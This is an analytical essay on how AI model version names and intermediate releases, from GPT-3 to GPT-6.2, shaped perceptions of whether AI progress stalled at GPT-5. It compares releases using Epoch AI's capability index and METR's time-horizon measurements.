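# How intermediate releases and version names shape the perception of AI progress

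## What version names such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 stand for

The companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, release new models every few months. Each company decides when to release a model and what to call it, using version names such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Between the two, it released a dozen or more intermediate models, whose names either kept the main number at 4 or dropped GPT altogether. Much of the press took GPT-5 as a sign that AI progress had stalled, and observers still disagree about why. Some think the gain since GPT-4 was large but had reached the public gradually, over several releases. Others blame the expectations attached to the number 5, or think that progress really had slowed.

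The dispute turns partly on what a step from 4 to 5 stands for, and that is less settled than the numbering suggests.

### How a model is made

A language model begins with pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network a very large collection of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, so that it predicts the next token better. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, which makes it a poor assistant. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, said in a November 2024 interview that pretraining takes months on tens of thousands of chips (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

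Post-training is everything that follows pretraining. The developer shows the base model examples of good answers, collects human judgements about which of two replies is better, and uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, similarly says that pretraining creates the capabilities and later techniques draw them out for particular uses. He concedes that newer methods blur the line between the phases.

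Reasoning training is a form of post-training that became important in 2024. The model receives a hard problem, usually in mathematics, science or programming, and writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A program checks the answer, and training reinforces the attempts that got it right. Because no human has to grade the answers, the developer can repeat this on a huge number of problems. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a companion method in which the developer uses a lot of compute to get solutions from the strongest available model, for instance by taking the most common answer from a thousand attempts, and then trains the new model on those solutions.

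Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that post-training probably accounts for less than 5% of training compute (the arithmetic operations that go into making a model) in models without reasoning training. From around September 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers could gain at least as much from tripling post-training compute as from tripling pretraining compute, so they could release a much stronger model without pretraining a new one.

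A new version name can stand for very different kinds of work. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 were new base models. GPT-4 Turbo was mainly a cheaper GPT-4 that accepted longer documents. GPT-4o, whose "o" stands for "omni", handled text, images and sound in a single model and also cost less to run. OpenAI made o1 by adding reasoning training, probably to GPT-4o. The ending "mini" usually marks a small model trained on the output of a larger one. This process, called distillation, can bring the small model close to the larger one's performance at a fraction of the cost. Developers also sometimes change a model without changing its name. OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in May, August and November 2024, which programmers told apart by the date at the end of a technical identifier.

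OpenAI rarely discloses which base model each named release is built on, so outsiders have to infer it. The AI Futures Project did this using knowledge cutoff dates and prices. A base model's knowledge stops where its training text stops, so models with different cutoff dates probably do not share a base. Larger models cost more to run, so similar prices suggest similar sizes. The group used these clues to draw a family tree in which GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 are separate base models.

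Version names don't always seem to reflect how models are related. In the online discussion *4.1 is also based on the same base model as 4o*, a commenter reports that Pokrass, an OpenAI developer, said in a 2025 interview that the standard GPT-4.1 came from new mid-training and post-training on top of an older pretrained model. Pokrass apparently didn't name the older model, but it is probably GPT-4o's. As supporting evidence, the discussion cites experiments in which either model, when trained on numbers generated by the other, picked up the other's preference for a particular animal. Such transfer seems to depend on a shared starting point.

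The group also guessed that GPT-5 would be GPT-4.5, or a new base model of similar size, with reasoning training added. That guess also looks wrong now. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. If that is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

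### The releases from GPT-3 to GPT-6.2

The table below is selective, and its rows are organized by OpenAI's releases. The earliest dates come from Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, and several 2026 dates come from AI Stats, an unofficial tracker. Where OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, the third column gives the most likely inference.

| Date | OpenAI | What changed | Anthropic and Google, around the same time |
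|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | New base model | |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | Post-training to follow instructions | |
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT | Post-training for conversation | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | New base model | Claude (March), Claude 2 (July) |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Lower price, longer inputs | Gemini 1.0 (December), Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024), Claude 3 (March 2024) |
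| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Text, images and sound in one model; lower price | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) |
| September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | Reasoning training | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version (October) |
| December 2024 | o1 | Reasoning training | Gemini 2.0 Flash (December) |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Larger base model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | New later training on an older pretrained model | |
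| April 2025 | o3, o4-mini | Reasoning training | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Fast and reasoning models under one name | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) |
| November–December 2025 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Mostly post-training | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 (November) |
| February–April 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Better pretraining, starting with GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview (April) |
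| June 2026 (limited preview) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | Three sizes with names of their own | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | New whole number, new top tier | |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | Smaller models of the GPT-6 generation | Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon (both by mid-November) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Better results with fewer output tokens | |

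OpenAI's whole-number releases are unevenly spaced. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came only 13 months after GPT-5. The intermediate numbers do not always follow release order either, as OpenAI released GPT-4.1 two months after GPT-4.5.

### How OpenAI arrived at the name GPT-5

By informal convention, each new whole number in the GPT series marks a large increase in training compute, often put at about a hundredfold. GPT-5 probably broke this convention, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5.

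When OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024, it said it was resetting its counter to 1 because reasoning models represented a new level of capability. It named the successor to o1 "o3" because O2 is the brand of a European telephone company. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had two model series, and the numbers didn't show how a model in one compared with a model in the other.

In a public roadmap of 12 February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's range of models had become complicated. He promised to simplify it and wrote that he wanted a return to "magic unified intelligence". Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, reproduces the text. GPT-4.5 would come next, as the last OpenAI model without a chain of thought (the written-out intermediate steps). GPT-5 would follow as a system that combined much of the company's technology, including o3, which OpenAI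 would no longer release separately. GPT-4.5 was known internally as Orion. OpenAI held back the name GPT-5 because Orion's gains fell short, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which draws on reporting by The Information.

Half a year before its release, "GPT-5" already meant a merger of two product lines, not necessarily a newly pretrained model. Anyone who expected a newly pretrained model because of the number was relying on an older naming pattern.

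In April 2025, two months after publishing its roadmap, OpenAI changed its mind and released o3 after all. The AI Futures Project points out that this was not the model OpenAI had shown in December 2024. The organisation behind ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, confirmed that the two differed. The December model had also used about 100 times as much compute on that test as the April one. The AI Futures Project's explanation is that the first o3 cost too much to sell, and that OpenAI later gave the next free name in the series to a cheaper model built on GPT-4.1. The Decoder instead describes o3 as a descendant of GPT-4o. The two accounts differ less than they seem to if GPT-4.1 was itself built on GPT-4o's pretraining.

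OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, much as the roadmap had described it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) calls it a "unified system". The name covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model that thought longer before answering, and a router, a program that sent each request to one or the other. Two people could form opposite opinions of GPT-5 in its first week because the router had sent their questions to different models.

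### Two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's naming scheme was tidier at first. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 in three sizes named after kinds of writing. Haiku was small and fast, Sonnet was in the middle, and Opus was the largest and most capable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the Lex Fridman Podcast that each new generation should shift the whole trade-off between cost and intelligence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, cost about as much and ran about as fast as Claude 3 Sonnet but was smarter than Claude 3 Opus.

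In October 2024 Anthropic announced and released a noticeably different model under an existing name, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many users called it "Sonnet 3.6" to tell the two apart. When Lex Fridman raised the matter on his podcast, Amodei agreed that "we should have had a better name", but insisted that the company never changes a model's weights without telling anyone.

Amodei said that "no one's figured out naming" and attributed the difficulty to how models are made. When pretraining was most of the work, a developer could train several sizes together, give the family one number and start again for the next generation. But some sizes take much longer to train than others, so a family no longer comes out together. A developer that improves its pretraining can also quickly produce a better model of the same size and shape as the old one, and the scheme has no obvious name for it. Ordinary software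 moves from 3.7 to 3.8 along a single line, he said, whereas models differ in speed, price and character as well as ability.

Anthropic's later releases support Amodei's explanation, though he speaks for only one company and had an embarrassing label to defend. He said in the same interview that Anthropic still planned to release a Claude 3.5 Opus. Anthropic never released it, and the next Opus was numbered 4. The next Sonnet, released in February 2025, was called Claude 3.7 Sonnet, skipping 3.6, a number users had already assigned unofficially.

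### Numbers and tiers in 2026

OpenAI adopted its own naming scheme in June 2026. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the number now identifies a model's generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are "durable capability tiers" that can advance at their own pace. Sol was the flagship, Terra the balanced model and Luna the cheap one. OpenAI presented Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, so a higher number could mean similar performance for less money. Three months later, GPT-6 added a tier above Sol, called Astra.

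OpenAI has updated the tiers separately. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*, the company began the generation with Astra in September and raised Sol to 6.1 at its developer conference a few weeks later. Astra went straight from 6 to 6.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* therefore compares the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra and the new Sol mainly with GPT-6.1 Sol. This gives one announcement two comparison baselines, the earlier models against which people judge a new one.

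When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to the ordinary ChatGPT window in October 2026, paying subscribers got GPT-6 Sol and users of the Free and low-cost Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, Business Today reported. For most ChatGPT users, "GPT-6" therefore meant one of these two models rather than Astra, and a free user's opinion of GPT-6 is evidence about Luna.

By this time the tier could matter as much as the number. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives scores on a combined index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 57, level with the older GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-6.2 Astra reached 62. Across companies, higher version numbers do not correspond to higher scores. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 60. Anthropic also pairs a number with a tier name, and Fable has now joined Opus and Sonnet. Google now names its Gemini 4 models after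 chemical elements, including Carbon, Neon and, for the small model, Hydrogen. Mowshowitz thinks this system "makes no sense at all", because Google keeps changing the logic behind it.

### Two measures that do not depend on names

Version names cannot show how far one model is ahead of another, so testing the competing explanations requires a measure that does not depend on names. Two such measures come up repeatedly in the debate.

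The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a language model, estimated from several dozen benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Few models have taken all of the same benchmarks, and a raw percentage on an easy one means little beside a percentage on a hard one. Epoch therefore borrows a method from educational testing. It assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

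score = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ)),

where Cₘ is the model's capability, Dᵦ the benchmark's difficulty, αᵦ the steepness with which scores on that benchmark rise as capability grows, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A computer then looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all known results at once. Only the differences between C and D affect the fit, so the scale needs two fixed points. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has to specify the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because there are two.

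The index can rank models that were never tested on the same benchmark, whatever their names. By this measure, GPT-4 led for about a year, and o1, which has no GPT number, had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. But ten points on the scale do not correspond to a known amount of useful work, and the index does not measure abilities that the benchmarks do not test. Small gaps can also be noise. In a table by Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 (90% confidence interval 142.6 to 147.3) and o3 scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5), so their intervals overlap.

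The time horizon comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and has models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to each model's decline. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. A horizon of one hour means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may finish in minutes. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter for the same model.

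Human working time is easier to grasp than an index point and, unlike a percentage score, has no built-in maximum. But the measure depends on having enough long tasks. Once a model completes nearly everything in the set, the curve no longer crosses 50% within the range METR has tested, and the estimate becomes a guess about tasks the model has not attempted. The tasks also have clearer instructions and results that are easier to check than most paid work, so a horizon of a day does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a day.

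## The view that many small releases hid a large gain

After GPT-5 came out, New Scientist wrote that its modest gains pointed to a slowdown in AI, the New Yorker asked what would follow if the technology never got much better, and the Financial Times asked whether it was "hitting a wall". Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, replied that the press was comparing GPT-5 with the wrong models, since it used rivals a few months old after comparing GPT-4 with much older technology. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-5* that earlier releases had already delivered the most impressive recent advances, so what GPT-5 added looked small.

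People who hold this view differ on how large the gain was. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that the jump from April 2024 to April 2025 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lovely made a weaker claim, that the whole gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was "potentially in the same ballpark" as that earlier jump. Mowshowitz conceded that the direct step from GPT-4o and o3 to GPT-5 was much smaller. Analysts at Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but did not rank them.

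The view is right only if the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was large and came in steps too small to impress people. The evidence that the gain was large is better than the evidence that the steps were small.

### How large the gain was

Lovely reports that GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on a composite of leading benchmarks and GPT-5 scored 69, and that at least 136 newer models had overtaken GPT-4. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. Processing a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. Peter Gostev, another commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with current models and struggled to find an interesting task that the old model could do at all.

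In this debate, "large" usually means large compared with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but hardly any test covers GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, before GPT-5 arrived, models were already close to the maximum score on most benchmarks where GPT-3 had scored meaningfully. o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Epoch therefore used different benchmarks for each generation. It picked ones that people in AI cited widely at the time, favouring those that the older model struggled with, and counted how many percentage points the newer model gained.

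Choosing benchmarks that the older model mostly fails suits Epoch's stated purpose of capturing "perceived progress", but it can't show which of the two steps was larger. Such benchmarks leave the newer model a lot of room to improve, so a big gain is likely in both generations. Epoch calls the approach naive and the comparison subjective. It also points out that measuring gains in raw percentage points equates a rise from 50% to 55% with a rise from 90% to 95%, though the second is arguably harder.

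Epoch probably understates GPT-5's gain because it had no results for the original March 2023 GPT-4 on three of the tests. It used a June 2023 version for graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and hard competition problems (MATH Level 5), and an April 2024 version for a mock American mathematics contest (Mock AIME). If those later versions were better than the original, the true gain was larger.

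New Scientist reached the opposite conclusion from older tests. Its reporter, Alex Wilkins, had written that on many benchmarks GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks he meant, he named MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 scored only a few points higher. On HumanEval, the three scores were 0%, 67% and 93.4%. Lovely attributes the smaller gains to saturation, since only 14 points remained to be gained on MMLU after GPT-4, which made another 42-point gain impossible.

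He is right about that, but saturation may not account for the whole difference. Under the S-shaped function in Epoch's capability formula, gains near the ceiling count for more. If o3's 93% stands in for GPT-5's score, the MMLU results convert to a gain of about 2.1 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 0.8 units from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Any questions with faulty answer keys would lower the real ceiling and narrow the gap between those two gains somewhat. Because MMLU is nearly saturated, it has no room to show a second leap, so it cannot be evidence for one and is only weak evidence against one.

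METR's time horizon has no such fixed maximum, and both Lovely and Epoch rely on it. The table gives 50% horizons on METR's original tasks and on the set it introduced in January 2026.

| | Original tasks | Tasks of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | no result |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | no result |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold | unknown |
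| Gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold | 61-fold |

Lovely accepts that the original figures suggest "a relative slowdown", but notes that GPT-5 followed its predecessor five months sooner than GPT-4 had. Adjusted for time, the gain was slightly faster for GPT-5. GPT-4's 36-fold gain in 34 months is a doubling about every 6.6 months, while GPT-5's 25-fold gain in 29 months is a doubling about every 6.2 months. Epoch AI considers both gains consistent with the long-term trend.

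The newer 61-fold figure and the older 36-fold one don't show that GPT-5 was the bigger leap, because they come from different task sets. METR (2026) re-measured only 14 models on the new set, which has 228 tasks instead of 170 and about twice as many that take people eight hours or more. It left out GPT-3 because testing it would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. GPT-4's estimate fell by 35% on the new tasks, and GPT-3's might have changed too.

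The ratio between GPT-4 and GPT-5 more than doubled with the new tasks, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Its intervals are also wide, from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5, so a single multiple such as 25 or 61 is only a rough measure of the gain.

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, allows another rough comparison. In an analysis with data up to December 2025, Epoch extended the index to models from before 2023. InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, scored 104.6, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150. GPT-4 was 21 points above InstructGPT, and GPT-5 was 24 points above GPT-4. The original GPT-3 was presumably weaker than InstructGPT, which would make the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 about equal to the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch warns against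 relying on the early scores, and its interval for InstructGPT runs from 80 to 112.

These figures best support Lovely's claim that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by more than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5, the model most early ChatGPT users knew. The ECI score rose 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 7 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the time horizon grew 25-fold, compared with 9-fold.

The evidence supports Ball's claim less well. From GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the ECI rose by about 20 points and the time horizon grew about 14-fold, but both gains were smaller than in the step to GPT-4. Ball was also speaking of usefulness, however, which may not track performance. Another commentator in Zvi Mowshowitz's post suggests that with each generation, the jump in ability has become smaller while the jump in use has grown. He argues that many applications need only a little more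 reliability, so a small improvement can make several of them practical at once.

Other companies' models also made large gains. Gostev said he could have drawn the same chart for Claude or Gemini, and the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's ECI supports his claim. Claude Opus 4 scores 23.5 points above Claude 2, and the first Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 27.7 points above Gemini 1.0 Pro.

It is harder to tell how far these measures reflect what most people use AI for. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found that progress on three of them (the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests) sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

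Epoch notes that the three measures that show acceleration lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. Lovely also cautions about benchmarks, citing a METR experiment in which AI tools seemed to slow programmers down even though the programmers thought they were working faster. So the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was large on technical work that can be checked, and probably about as large there as the gain before it. Someone who mainly wanted advice or help with writing may have seen a smaller gain.

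### How the gain arrived

The next table lists each model that set a record on the ECI between GPT-4 and GPT-5, with scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition. The last column gives the frontier step, which is how far the model's score exceeded the previous best from any developer.

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval | Frontier step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | |
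| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.3 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (updated) | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.1 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | fixed point | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini, with o1-preview | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.1 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 1.9 |
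| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.5 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed point | 2.5 |

OpenAI released o1-preview on the same day as o1-mini. It scores 135.8, slightly below the smaller model, so the table counts the two as one step.

GPT-5 itself added 2.5 of the 23.8 points, or about a tenth of the gain. The share depends on the edition of the index, because new benchmark results shift the older scores. In Epoch's data from the end of 2025, o3-pro scored 148.8 and GPT-5 added only 1.3 points. In both editions, about nine-tenths of the gain or more had reached the public before August 2025. Since o3-pro's interval extends above 150, the index can't establish that GPT-5 was better than o3-pro.

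This strongly supports the claim that most of GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4 came from earlier releases, but it is weaker support for the idea that the gain came in many small steps. During the first 15 months, four releases together added only 3.8 points, and the score of the last one falls within GPT-4's interval.

The September and December 2024 releases then added 12.7 points, more than half of the total. Both gains were well outside the margins of error. Each was nearly as large as GPT-4's seven-point lead over GPT-3.5, so if the public missed them, it was not because they were small on this index.

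Lovely's explanation fits these two jumps better than the idea that they were small. Reasoning models improved most in technical fields such as mathematics and programming, and a non-expert cannot easily tell a good answer to a hard mathematics problem from a bad one. Lovely calls the advances rapid but "largely illegible". They also arrived under the name o1, which did not suggest a successor to GPT-4.

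The gain is spread differently across releases when it is measured by time horizon. In Epoch AI's list of results on METR's original tasks, the record rose in ten steps, from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 137 minutes for GPT-5. The largest proportional step came with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the record from 8.6 minutes to 18.7. The same model added little more than a point on the ECI. o1-preview, by contrast, lengthened the horizon by only about a fifth, to 22 minutes. These estimates also have wide intervals, so the order of the larger steps is uncertain.

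The two measures do give similar results for the end of the series. GPT-5's horizon was about a fifth longer than that of Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. That difference is about a quarter of a doubling, out of the 4.7 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### From a predecessor to last month's rival

Lovely attributes the press reaction to GPT-5 to a change in what people compared new models with. In March 2023 most people could compare GPT-4 only with GPT-3.5, which was already about a year old when it became the model behind ChatGPT. By 2025 several companies were releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them, at a near-monthly pace. A reviewer with access to five recent models had no reason to go back to GPT-4. When GPT-5 did not beat all the recent models at everything, progress seemed to have failed, even though those models were part of the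 progress made since GPT-4.

GPT-5 had closer competition than GPT-4 did. In the end-of-2025 edition of the ECI, GPT-4 scored 11 points above the best earlier model from another company, Google's PaLM, which Google had not opened to the public. GPT-5 scored less than 3 points above xAI's Grok 4. Someone who judged each model only by its lead over its rivals would have thought GPT-4 about four times as impressive, even though GPT-5 improved on its predecessor about as much as GPT-4 had improved on InstructGPT.

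Leads have also become short. The Decoder reports 17 changes at the top of the index since Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead in February 2024, citing an analysis by Epoch's Jaeho Lee. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Both figures include models released after GPT-5. When leads are this short, each new leader is only a few weeks' worth of progress ahead of the previous one.

But competition cannot be the whole explanation. Seven of the ten record-setting releases in the ECI table were OpenAI's, and they account for 20.4 of the 23.8 points. OpenAI's o3-pro held the record when GPT-5 appeared, so GPT-5's step over the best earlier model would still have been 2.5 points if every rival had stopped work in 2023.

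It is less clear how much GPT-5 would have stood out if OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It would have led the other companies' models by about three points, but some of those models imitated OpenAI's reasoning models. Mowshowitz calls r1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "a pure fast follow". Without OpenAI's o1 to copy, other companies might have progressed more slowly, and GPT-5 might have stood out more.

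The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 also had intermediate releases. Lovely traces instruction-following, which turned GPT-3 from a curiosity into something people could use, to a version that OpenAI made available in 2021. InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 followed in 2022. GPT-3.5 scored about two-thirds of the way from InstructGPT to GPT-4 on the ECI. Few people outside the field were watching then, and most encountered the whole advance within a few months, through ChatGPT and then GPT-4. So intermediate releases seem to make the next whole-number version less surprising only if people have seen them.

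A person's baseline also depends on which kind of model they use. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, made this point in a video that Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes. Models improve steadily at any given price and speed, but progress looks faster to someone who uses the slow reasoning models than to someone who uses the fast ones, and faster still to someone who pays for the most expensive versions.

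The gap between these groups can be large. In the September 2026 edition of the ECI, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and its fast version, GPT-5.5 Instant, scores 143.6. The two models share a version number, but the 15-point difference between them is more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Mowshowitz suspects that many people judged GPT-5 by its fast model when they should have used the reasoning one. If so, they missed the large gain because the fast model had less of it, not because the gain came in small releases.

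### If o3 had been called GPT-5

After GPT-5's release, several people suggested that the name would have suited o3 better. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who wrote, "o3 should have been called GPT-5." Lovely suggested that OpenAI could have used the name in December 2024, when it announced o3 with double-digit gains on some of the hardest tests in mathematics, programming and science. He thinks o3 would have seemed more worthy of it.

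If OpenAI had named the April 2025 version of o3 "GPT-5", that model would have arrived 25 months after GPT-4 and scored 20.9 ECI points above it, nearly 90% of the real GPT-5's gain over GPT-4. The model released as GPT-5 in August would then have been an intermediate release, perhaps "GPT-5.5", adding 2.9 points in under four months. Few people would have called that a stall. The models are the same in both histories, so anyone whose opinion of AI progress would differ between them is responding to the names.

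But the experiment works only for people who compare a new model with the last whole-numbered version. In April 2025 the best earlier model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, released the month before. o3 exceeded it by 2.5 points, and GPT-5 advanced the frontier by the same amount in August. A reviewer who compared o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been just as disappointed under the new label.

Lovely's December date avoids this problem but creates another, because OpenAI never sold the expensive version of o3 that it demonstrated that month. If OpenAI had announced that version as "GPT-5" and then replaced it with a cheaper model in April, it might also have disappointed people.

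On the ECI, o1 is a better candidate for the name GPT-5. If OpenAI had held back o1-preview and o1-mini and released o1 as GPT-5 in December 2024, it would have beaten the best model then available, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (135.2), by 7.5 points. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by about the same margin. By releasing a preview three months early, OpenAI split a gain about as large as GPT-4's into two steps. This is the clearest case in the record of a release decision making progress look more gradual, although it is unclear whether the public would have cared about a leap mostly in mathematics and code.

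### How far the step sizes depend on the scale

All these comparisons of step size assume that a point on the ECI represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. This assumption is partly Epoch's choice. The S-shaped curve in its formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 88% to about 95%. Another curve could fit the same results and space the models differently. Epoch's 90% intervals do not cover this, because they describe only the uncertainty that remains after Epoch has chosen the curve.

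The choice of benchmarks also affects the result, since reasoning models will show larger gains on an index with many tests of mathematics and code than on one made up of, say, writing tasks. The frequency of releases can distort a trend too, because a series with more record-setting models can appear to rise faster. Epoch AI checked for this in its 2026 report on acceleration by drawing a straight line between successive records and using the daily values, and its broad conclusions held.

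The order of the models is more certain than the distances between them. Several intermediate models were better than GPT-4 and worse than GPT-5 on any scale that preserves the ranking, but the share of the gain that belongs to GPT-5 itself depends on the scale. For example, GPT-5 raised the record time horizon on METR's original tasks from 114 minutes to 138. That increase is about 6% of the gain since GPT-4 when measured in doublings, and 18% when measured in minutes.

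The difference is greater on the January 2026 tasks. METR estimates a horizon of 121 minutes for o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, so GPT-5's improvement over o3 accounts for 14% of the gain when measured in doublings and 44% when measured in minutes. These shares would be somewhat smaller if METR had also re-measured Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, which both came out after o3 and beat it on the original tasks.

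This makes it hard to argue both halves of the view at once. Measured in minutes, GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 is far larger than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3, which supports the claim that progress was enormous. But measuring in minutes also gives GPT-5 its largest share of the gain since GPT-4, up to 44%, so the small releases before it had not used up the improvement. Measured in doublings or ECI points, GPT-5's own step is small, as the view requires, but the whole gain since GPT-4 is then about as large as the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

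## The view that the name GPT-5 created the disappointment

On the ECI, GPT-5 improved on the best earlier model by about as much as o3 had in April 2025, and by slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had in March. Neither of those releases became a symbol of a stalled technology. A second explanation for GPT-5's different reception is its name. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been obvious leaps, so people took the 5 as a promise of another, and a normal step forward looked like a failure. Zvi Mowshowitz lists many causes and calls the name "the big one".

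### What GPT-3 and GPT-4 had taught people

The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote a post just after GPT-5's launch describing what each earlier version number had meant. GPT-2 astonished people in 2019 by writing coherent paragraphs that roughly stayed on topic. GPT-3 could follow instructions to some extent and pick up a task from a few examples. GPT-4 did well on a bar exam and was a useful assistant to programmers. A layperson could see the point of each advance without looking at a benchmark.

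Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who wrote the New Yorker's article on GPT-5, thinks the industry drew the same lesson. He told NPR in *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025) that a 2020 paper had predicted how much models would improve as they grew, and that GPT-3 and GPT-4 both matched the prediction. He said people had heard ever since GPT-4 that the next major model would be the next major leap.

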